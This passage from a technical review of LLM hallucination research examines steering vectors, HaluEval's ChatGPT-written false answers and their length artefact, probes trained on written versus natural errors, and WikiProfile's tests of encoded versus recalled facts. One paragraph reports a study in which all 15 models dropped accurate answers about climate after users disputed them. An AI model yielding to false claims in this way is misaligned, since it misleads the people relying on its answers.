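The two types of error also had different steering vectors. The HK− vector comes from comparing questions the model can't answer with questions it can, so it may mainly represent how familiar a subject is. The HK+ vector comes from comparing right and wrong answers to familiar questions. A fairer test would apply both vectors, and a random vector of the same size, to both types of error. If the random vector corrected nearly as many HK+ errors as the HK+ vector did, the vector's direction would matter little for correcting them.

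The amount of recovered knowledge also depends on how the researcher steers. In preliminary runs with Llama on Natural Questions, steering the MLP layers corrected 32% of HK+ errors, compared with 13% for the attention heads. But steering the MLP layers also made about 15% of the correct answers wrong, so the team chose the heads, which made the fewest correct answers wrong. At the same strength, steering the residual stream left no correct answers.

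Even the chosen method would break more answers than it corrects if a developer applied it to every answer. For example, on 1,000 known TriviaQA questions with Realistic prompts, Gemma answers about 37 incorrectly. Steering corrects about eight of these but breaks about 1.1% of the other 963 answers, or roughly eleven.

### Why models make different errors

Two models given the same prompt get mostly different questions wrong. The sets of questions that counted as known for any two models overlapped by about 82% on TriviaQA and 64% on Natural Questions. Even among questions that counted as known for both, the models' HK+ errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%. This is more than the roughly 2% to 7% expected by chance at these error rates, but much less than the overlap between two prompts for the same model.

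Near ties between possible answers would explain this pattern, because each model learned from different text and so has different close competitors for each answer. Mistral may have a near tie between the Indian and the Pacific Ocean for the Java Trench, while Llama has a clear favorite for that question but a near tie for Greenland's national animal. A new prompt would then change different answers in each model. The small overlap may come from questions that are confusing for every model or that have more than one correct answer.

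A list of HK+ errors therefore applies to only one model. A researcher who wants to study another model, or a new version of the same one, has to run the whole procedure again.

### Newer models

Simhi and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-27B, the largest model in these studies, and found confident errors at levels of certainty similar to or slightly higher than those in smaller models. There seems to be no published replication of the six-answer procedure on the leading models of 2026. Such models would probably answer far more of these questions correctly, but that doesn't tell us how often milder prompts would make them get the same questions wrong.

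Some recent work does show newer models changing their answers. For the 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but the staff found "clear failures of consistency" in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

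A chatbot that is wrong one day and right the next looks like HK+, but only if it answered without search. With search on, it might have found a better page on the second day. The model can also change. In an earlier trial, Full Fact reached ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through their APIs without specifying a model, so either company could have switched versions between two answers.

Models can also change a right answer to a wrong one under pressure from users. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers after users disputed them. Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since the models had evidently been able to give the right answer. But the users were asking them to change it, which makes the result closer to the Alice-Bob prompt than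 to the Truthful one. To find out whether a 2026 model also makes HK+ errors without such pressure, a researcher would have to fix the model version, turn search off, and compare a neutral instruction with no instruction.

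## HaluEval and similar sets: wrong answers written on request

The errors in WACK, CHOKE and HACK come from the model under study. Many other datasets use an easier method, in which a researcher asks a language model to write a plausible false answer to a question and labels it a hallucination. ChatGPT also wrote false examples for WACK, but WACK used them only in the prompt, whereas these datasets label the written answer itself.

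Researchers plant errors for practical reasons. Natural errors are infrequent, vary between models and are expensive to label, according to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of planted errors. A researcher who plants an error knows exactly where it is, and can make new ones if the old ones leak into training data.

### How ChatGPT wrote HaluEval

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) contains 35,000 items. ChatGPT wrote false material for 30,000 of them, split equally among question answering, dialogue and news summaries. The other 5,000 are ChatGPT's responses to user requests, which people checked for hallucinations.

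For the question-answering part, ChatGPT received a question, the right answer and a passage containing the relevant facts, along with instructions to act as a "hallucination answer generator". The prompt described four kinds of mistake: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and drawing a conclusion that the passage doesn't support. In one example in the prompt, the question was which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road, the right answer was U.S. Highway 60 and the sample false answer was U.S. Highway 70.

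ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, using two versions of the instructions. Li and colleagues then prompted it to choose the "best and correct answer", although both were supposed to be false. They wanted to keep the more plausible one.

This filter favours any answer that happens to be true. One HaluEval question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, and the right answer is "Conservative". If ChatGPT had written "Labour Party" and "the Tories" as its two false answers, a good judge would have picked "the Tories", and the dataset would have labeled a correct answer a hallucination. Li and colleagues describe no human check of the 30,000 written items, and they acknowledge that the process still needs quality control. They also say that one of the four kinds of mistake, misunderstanding the question, produces statements that are factually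 correct but conflict with the context.

The dialogue and summary parts of HaluEval supply a text that the output has to match, so they are not closed-book. The question-answering part can be used with or without its source passage. ChatGPT saw the passage when it wrote the false answers, but in the basic test a model judges an answer without seeing the passage.

### How length gives the label away

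The prompt allowed a false answer to have "about 5 more words" than the right one, but Namjoo and colleagues found that ChatGPT's false answers average 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3. The six-feature classifier that they had tried on TruthfulQA, where its AUROC was 0.715, separated these false answers from the right ones with an AUROC of 0.973.

Later benchmarks have the same problem. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval, and the same classifier scored 0.971 on those items. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, report that a simple word-based classifier reached 0.84 using only HaluBench's answers, so they filtered the dataset before using it. Features other than length also help identify false answers. In MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical research with false answers written by a model, Namjoo and colleagues got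 0.710 from word count and 0.821 from all six features.

*The Illusion of Progress* cites the longer false answers in HaluEval as further evidence that hallucinations tend to be wordy. HaluEval can't support that conclusion, because its right answers came from an existing answer key and ChatGPT wrote its false ones. The difference in length may only reflect these different sources.

A model that hasn't been trained on HaluEval may not use answer length as a cue. When Li and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could tell a false answer from the right one with both available, it scored 49.2%, about the same as guessing. A detector trained on HaluEval is more likely to use the cue, and it can score very well by learning that short answers are true.

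### A false sentence is not a model's error

In HaluEval's main test, models judge answers instead of writing them. For each question, the model is given either the right answer or the false one, chosen at random, and has to decide whether it contains a hallucination. Without the passage, ChatGPT was correct 62.6% of the time, Claude 2 69.8% and GPT-3 49.2%. Alpaca, a small open model, scored 6.7%, so far below chance that it probably often failed to give a usable yes or no.

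Most of ChatGPT's mistakes came from accepting false answers, which it did 3,109 times. If about half of the 10,000 items were false, it accepted 62% of the false answers but rejected only about 13% of the right ones. Supplying facts from Wikipedia raised its accuracy to 76.8%.

These scores measure how well a model checks an answer supplied by someone else. A model might name the right party when asked about the Royal Spa Centre, yet accept the wrong answer, "Labour Party", when shown it. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, includes a "HaluEval Score", the percentage of texts that a model classifies correctly. A model with a higher score is better at spotting false text but may still invent just as many answers of its own.

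The later WACK paper uses an even simpler method. Simhi and colleagues gave Mistral a question and its correct answer, followed by the words "Incorrect Answer:", and let it write up to five tokens. Mistral wrote that the Nile empties into the Atlantic Ocean, that Count Basie mainly played the trumpet and that the planet with a great red spot is Saturn. Simhi and colleagues accepted any completion that didn't contain the correct answer, so a correct answer in different words could have been accepted as false. The Nile example is arguable, since some definitions of the Atlantic include the Mediterranean.

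The answer about Saturn is false, so the error label is correct, but it doesn't show whether any model would make that mistake. Mistral was given "Jupiter" and asked for a wrong answer. To find out whether Llama gets the planet wrong, a researcher has to ask Llama the question, because feeding it the false answer only makes it process Mistral's text.

This distinction can easily get lost when one study reuses another's dataset. ChatGPT wrote the false answers in HaluEval's question-answering items on request, and the human annotators worked on the separate set of 5,000 responses. But *MultiHaluDet* (2026) describes the question-answering items as human-annotated, with labels "derived from real LLM outputs". The second dataset in *MultiHaluDet* contains real errors, which a small model, Gemma-2-2B, made on TriviaQA questions. However, its correct answers come from TriviaQA's answer key, so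 a detector could again learn to recognise who wrote an answer rather than whether it is correct.

The labels on HaluEval's 5,000 human-checked ChatGPT responses do describe a model's behaviour. Three people checked each response, and a majority found hallucinations in 977 of them (19.5%). Li and colleagues had sampled three responses to each of about 52,000 requests and kept the 5,000 requests whose responses differed most, so 19.5% is not ChatGPT's usual error rate. The labels cover irrelevant content as well as false or unverifiable claims.

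A successor, HaluEval 2.0, contains 8,770 questions and counts the false statements in models' own responses. Bang and colleagues report that the hallucination rate on this benchmark rose from 26% to 34% when researchers replaced greedy decoding with a form of sampling. A collection of pre-written answers cannot show this effect because its text doesn't change with the tested model's settings.

### Training a probe on written errors

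Researchers often train probes on written errors, since they can compute a model's activations for any text. The activations depend only on the text so far, so they are the same whether Llama produced "Saturn" after a given prompt or a researcher put it there. But a written set contains many errors the model would never make and omits many that it does make.

Simhi and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two sets of probes. They trained one on a "generic" dataset, which combined correct answers with false ones that Mistral had written. They trained the other on "model-specific" data, which combined each model's own correct answers with the HK+ errors it made after seeing false examples. The prompts in both datasets began with false examples. They tested all the probes on the model's own correct answers and HK+ errors.

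The generic probes did worse for all three models, on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Mistral had written the false answers in the generic dataset, but the generic probes had no advantage when tested on Mistral's own errors.

The choice of test favours the model-specific probes, which were trained and tested on the same kind of data. For the generic probes, the test data differed from the training data in two ways. The answers came from the model itself, and the questions were all ones that the model could answer, whereas the generic dataset also included questions it couldn't. A fairer comparison would train the generic probes on known questions only, and test both sets of probes on errors that neither had been trained on, such as mistakes after ordinary questions. The result does support the narrower claim that written errors are a poor substitute for HK+ errors when the aim is to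 detect HK+ errors.

A second experiment tested whether activations at the end of the question, before the model had answered, could predict an error. Model-specific probes trained at that point worked well, while generic probes scored near or below chance. A probe can't learn this task from a generic dataset, because the activations at the end of "Which planet has a 'great red spot'?" are identical whether the researcher then adds "Jupiter" or "Saturn", so they carry no information about the label.

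Simhi and colleagues therefore had to train the generic probes on activations from the end of the answer and test them on activations from before it. When they did the same with model-specific probes for Mistral, accuracy reached 60% to 70% in some layers on TriviaQA but stayed low on Natural Questions. So the change of position may explain much of the generic probes' failure on Natural Questions, while on TriviaQA the training data seem to matter as well.

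### Other comparisons of written and natural errors

An earlier study, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), ran the test in both directions. Llama-2-13B wrote news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions from supplied information, and annotators marked anything the information didn't support. The comparison set was artificial errors, made by editing either the response or the supplied information until the two no longer matched. These tasks aren't closed-book, but the same question about training data applies. The table gives F1 scores for detecting Llama's own errors.

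| Task | Probe trained on Llama's errors | Probe trained on artificial errors | Random guessing, tuned for the best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on artificial errors did no better than guessing on Llama's errors, although it scored 0.99 on other artificial errors. Probes trained on Llama's errors scored 0.90 and 0.94 on artificial errors in the conversation and restaurant tasks. For those two tasks, natural errors were therefore the better training material, even when each probe was tested on the kind of error it wasn't trained on. On summaries, however, a probe trained on Llama's errors scored only 0.17 on artificial ones, perhaps partly because the two sets of annotators had different instructions.

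Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, studied statements without a supplied text, which is closer to a closed-book test. They reran earlier experiments with a probe trained on true and false sentences. The false sentences mostly came from replacing a fact with a random alternative, which produced claims such as that hydrogen has an atomic number of 34 or that zebras fly. Servedio and colleagues object that a model would rarely write such sentences.

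For OPT-6.7B, the probe averaged up to 71% accuracy on constructed sentences about new topics. On 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, accuracy was at most 64%, but it rose to about 73% when the researchers raised the score a sentence needed to count as true from 0.5 to nearly 0.9. The probe could still partly separate true sentences from false ones, but it gave high truth scores to many of OPT's false sentences. We would expect this if a model's own errors are more plausible to the model than random substitutions are.

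Servedio and colleagues then built more realistic datasets, either by choosing false alternatives to which the tested model assigned a high probability or by collecting the model's own answers to questions. They conclude that the earlier findings hold only in part, and that applying them to model-generated text "remains challenging".

### Where written errors are useful

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, divide hallucination benchmarks into natural, semi-natural and synthetic. Semi-natural benchmarks collect real errors under conditions designed to cause them. They class HaluEval's written answers as synthetic and warn that a detector's score on such data may not carry over to natural errors. By their definitions, WACK's HK+ errors would be semi-natural.

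Synthetic errors are suitable for testing systems that check text, such as fact-checkers and model graders, because these systems have to recognise a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. Researchers can also choose the types of error and include equal numbers of true and false answers, which is hard to do with natural errors. They still need to match the true and false answers for length and style, and have people check a sample of the labels.

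Written answers can't provide a hallucination rate, because the researchers decide how many of them are false. *CHORD* (2026) avoids this problem by having the tested model answer HaluEval's questions. It hides the written false answer from the model and uses it only to help evaluate the response. *CHORD* supplies the passage, but a researcher could leave it out to make the test closed-book. The written answer would then help only when the model made the same mistake as ChatGPT. If the model said that the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre belonged to the Liberal Party, neither "Conservative" nor "Labour Party" would match, and the grader would have to rely on the gold answer.

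## WikiProfile: stored facts that a question fails to bring out

A model's own wrong answer is better evidence about the model than one written on request, but it still doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact. Simhi and colleagues assign the HK− label after six failed answers to a single question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduced WikiProfile, a dataset that tests more directly whether a model has stored a fact. For each of its 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, the researchers check whether a model can complete the original text and whether it can answer questions about the fact without that text. If it can complete the text but can't answer the questions, they conclude that the fact is in the weights and the model failed to recall it.

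### Ten questions for each fact

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the construction. From the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, it picked out names, dates and other details that should be hard to guess from the preceding text and unlikely to change, and then wrote questions about them. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. A direct question asks for the bassist, and a reverse question names Paterson and asks for the band. Each has two wordings, one close to Wikipedia's and one more conversational, and all four questions also have a multiple-choice version. The last two items test whether the model has stored the fact. Given the Wikipedia text up to the missing name, the model either completes the sentence or answers a question about it.

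The pipeline also answered the open questions using Google Search. If the search returned several answers or the question needed clarifying, the pipeline dropped the whole fact. This should remove many of the faults that researchers found in Natural Questions. About 2,200 of 5,000 candidate facts remained.

Calderon and colleagues then read the 237 facts for which four leading models all failed the same question, and removed 43. They found three errors in a sample of 50 other facts that three of the four models missed. Answer key errors therefore probably explain only a small share of the failures. Some of the remaining questions are odd. One asks whose activities the FBI tried to subvert by placing an operative in the local Black Panthers organisation. The gold answer is Fred Hampton, a leader of the group, but "The Black Panther Party" is a reasonable reply.

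### When a model has encoded a fact and when it knows it

Each model answers each question eight times at a temperature of 1. A model grader marks the answers, and the question's score is

g = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and refusals don't count. A model passes a question if g is above 0.5.

A model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two storage tests. It knows the fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. The researchers test knowledge both with and without thinking, which means letting the model write intermediate text before its answer. They test encoding only without thinking, because thinking might let a model work out a fact it had never stored.

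These tests sort facts into five profiles. The paper's running example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The table shows how a model might behave under each profile.

| Profile | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Direct recall | It completes the Wikipedia text with "the Boardwalk" and answers all four questions without thinking. |
| Recall with thinking | It completes the text but names the wrong band when asked who played a first gig at the Boardwalk. After writing down what it recalls about Manchester bands, it answers "Oasis". |
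| Recall failure | It completes the text but still names the wrong band after thinking. |
| Encoding failure | It completes the text with another club and fails the questions with or without thinking. |
| Inference without encoding | It cannot complete the text. With thinking, it reasons that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk, and passes all four questions. |

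The last profile is rare, at 3% of facts or fewer for every model.

### Results for 13 models

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. For seven of them, the table shows the share of facts in each group except inference without encoding.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% | 2% |
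| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 18% | 18% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 66% | 10% | 20% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 10% | 4% | 29% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 1% | 13% | 85% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly every fact but failed to recall 26% of all facts directly, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these rates fell to 11% and 12%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly.

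The smallest Gemma model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest recalled about 47%. These figures suggest that recall improves with size, although the paper concludes that larger models store more but do not necessarily recall better. Recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the largest model mainly because a fact counts as a recall failure only if the model has encoded it.

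Rare facts were harder to recall, even though Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all of them. It had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones.

Most models also did worse on reverse questions, a pattern earlier researchers had called the reversal curse. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. But in the multiple-choice version, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the link in both directions and struggle only with producing the answer, whereas earlier researchers often explained the reversal curse as a failure to learn the link both ways.

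This is reasonable evidence of a link, but recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. In the multiple-choice question about Paterson's band, one of the four options is Friends Again, which the question rules out. A model might also choose Love and Money because it associates that band with Friends Again, even if it has stored nothing about Paterson.

### One pass against four

A model needs only one pass to have encoded a fact but four to know it. This creates a gap even if the Wikipedia text gives no help at all. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the text, and that the results are independent. The share of facts it encodes is

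1 − 0.1² = 99%

and the share it knows is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

These figures resemble GPT-5's, but here the model does equally well on every question, so the 33-point gap comes entirely from the definitions. In practice, a model that passes one wording of a question will usually pass the other, so the results are not fully independent and the actual effect should be smaller.

The same arithmetic weakens the comparison between popular and rare facts. If the chance of passing is 95% for popular facts and 88% for rare ones, 99.8% and 98.6% are counted as encoded, but only 81% and 60% are counted as known. The encoding test is too easy to reveal the modest difference in difficulty, which therefore looks like a large difference in recall.

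Calderon and colleagues chose this asymmetry deliberately, arguing that one successful completion is enough to show that a model has stored a fact, whereas knowledge should not depend on how someone asks. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the size of the gap depend heavily on how many questions the test for knowledge includes. With only the two direct questions, GPT-5 would have failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had encoded. Adding the reverse questions raises this to about 35%.

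The paper's robustness checks don't address this problem. The researchers tried five other pass marks, the strictest being 0.99, and the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts. This shows that the models could complete the texts consistently, but the number of questions stayed the same. A fairer comparison would ask one question both with and without the Wikipedia text.

Other checks are more reassuring. Counting partly correct answers as passes changed the main figures by only a few points. Resampling showed that eight answers per question were enough to estimate a model's pass rate on each task to within about half a percentage point. The reverse questions remained harder when the researchers included facts the models had not encoded, and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

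Calderon and colleagues also ran 104 tests for an effect of wording and found no significant effect. They compared overall results, so a model could pass 80% of questions in each wording, but not the same 80%. The tests show that neither wording is harder on average, but a particular fact could still be easier to recall in one of them. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Kim and colleagues, who recovered many answers by rephrasing questions.

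### Could the model guess from the text?

The storage tests supply about 100 words of context, which a model might use to guess the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to reject facts that were easy to guess, but its instructions gave a doubtful example of a suitable fact. In that example, the model has to complete a sentence by naming the event whose opening and closing ceremonies were held at the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens, which is the first modern Olympics. A model that has stored the location of those games but nothing about the stadium could still complete the sentence. Turning off thinking prevents long written deductions, but a model could still make this kind of guess.

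The smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of the facts, so most of the texts do not make the answer easy for every model to guess. GPT-5 has far more world knowledge, however, and can presumably guess better. A good control would test a model on facts from after its training data ended. The model cannot have stored those facts, so any it completed would be guesses.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with a test that gives the model much less help. The test supplies the first token of the gold answer and lets the model finish it. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers to English questions whose gold answer had at least two tokens. A random first token made the models less accurate, so the gain did not come merely from supplying a first token.

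The first token also narrows the choice of answers, so Sok and colleagues acknowledge that a corrected answer alone does not show that the model had stored the fact. To control for this, they compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that began the same type of answer and were equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct tokens with more confidence, which suggests that they had stored some information about the answer. WikiProfile has no comparable control for its paragraphs.

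Even if every completion reflects a stored fact, the rate of 95% to 98% applies only to facts like those in WikiProfile, which come from the first paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to include it in training data, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other sources. A model may have stored far fewer of the facts in SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience, whose questions can concern obscure or specialised details.

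The instructions also told models to reply only with an answer, so some wrong answers are probably forced guesses. WikiProfile can show that a model failed to produce a stored fact, but not whether the model would have declined to answer if given the option.

### What the model's activations add

Some researchers look for stored facts in a model's activations instead. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question, trained a probe to predict which answers were correct, and used it to choose one of the 30. On TriviaQA questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct only occasionally answered correctly, the probe's choices were much more accurate than the model's usual answers, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points. The activations therefore contained information about which answer was right, even though the model usually did not give that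 answer.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a measure of knowledge. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

A model has hidden knowledge if scores computed from its activations give a higher K than any scores computed from its token probabilities.

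In one example, Gemma 2 9B is asked who manufactures the Volvo B58, a bus. It usually answers "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The researchers list two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's probability of generating each answer is higher for the correct one in three of the eight pairs, so K is 0.375. A probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight, so K is 1.

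The full study tested three models with seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on token probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. When they added the gold answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all the questions. This is strong evidence against treating repeated failure as proof that a fact is missing. The six-answer test would almost certainly have labeled all of these questions HK−.

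Ranking the right answer first does not show that the model knows it. If a question asks who wrote a Polish novel and the gold answer is the only Polish name on the list, a probe might favour that name even if the model has not stored the author. *Inside-Out* reduces this risk by taking the wrong answers from the model's own samples, which are usually plausible, but cannot eliminate it.

Probes are also sensitive to the data used to train and test them. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task rarely beat a simple measure based on token probabilities when tested on a different kind of task. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that true and false statements become harder to distinguish using a model's activations as their wording moves away from that of the training text. This fits Calderon and colleagues' view that models recall facts best in the form they learned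 them in. A probe can therefore miss a stored fact because the wording is unfamiliar.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites two studies that give further reason for caution. One found that much of probes' accuracy came from superficial patterns in the questions. The other found that when a model hallucinates because it has retrieved incorrect knowledge, its activations look the same as when it answers correctly. A probe may therefore be unable to detect a falsehood the model has learned.

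### Why thinking helps

Thinking helps surprisingly much on WikiProfile, given that none of its questions requires several steps of reasoning. In models trained to think, thinking made correct answers more consistent, so Calderon and colleagues reject the explanation that it helps these models by making their answers more varied and giving them more chances to be right. Thinking made correct answers less consistent in the Gemma models, which were not trained to think but only prompted to do so step by step.

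Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded, but fewer than 20% of those they had not. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have encoded, rather than work out ones they haven't. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the facts a model has not encoded are probably also the hardest to work out.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, ran more direct experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, they replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simple questions generated from templates. A single copy of the sentence helped less. The model therefore seems to benefit from extra computation even when the text contains no information,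 though accuracy fell when the filler became very long.

The content of the thinking also matters. When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name with thinking turned off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with thinking off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length, which suggests that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve.

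Part of the paper's evidence comes from counting a question as solved if any of up to 100 attempts is correct. A lucky guess can meet this standard, especially when the answer is a year, so the improvements in single-answer accuracy are better evidence of recall.

Thinking can also introduce new errors. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the factual claims in the thinking were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more false claims and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. A false claim that the model makes while trying to recall the answer may therefore lead to a wrong final answer.

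### What "does not know" can mean

WikiProfile gives a rough idea of how misleading the WACK paper's "Do-not-know" heading for HK− could be for models of similar size. Gemma 3 4B had encoded about 36% of the facts it did not know without thinking, and Gemma 3 12B had encoded about 53% of the facts it did not know. These percentages do not apply directly to HK−, where the share of stored facts is probably lower, because a model can fail WikiProfile's test for knowledge by missing one question in four but gets an HK− question wrong every time.

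*Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a later study of how models find words, takes as given the main conclusion that recall, not encoding, limits what models can state. The evidence that models fail to produce some stored facts is strong because it comes from several methods, which use completed texts, first-token cues, probes and thinking. Any particular estimate of how many such facts there are has much less support, because with each method a good guess can be counted as a stored fact.

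"Does not know" is therefore too strong a label for a question that a model repeatedly gets wrong. "Did not answer correctly without thinking" avoids implying that the fact is missing. Even a failure to complete the original Wikipedia text would not prove that the fact is missing, because the model may have learned it from a page that words it differently.
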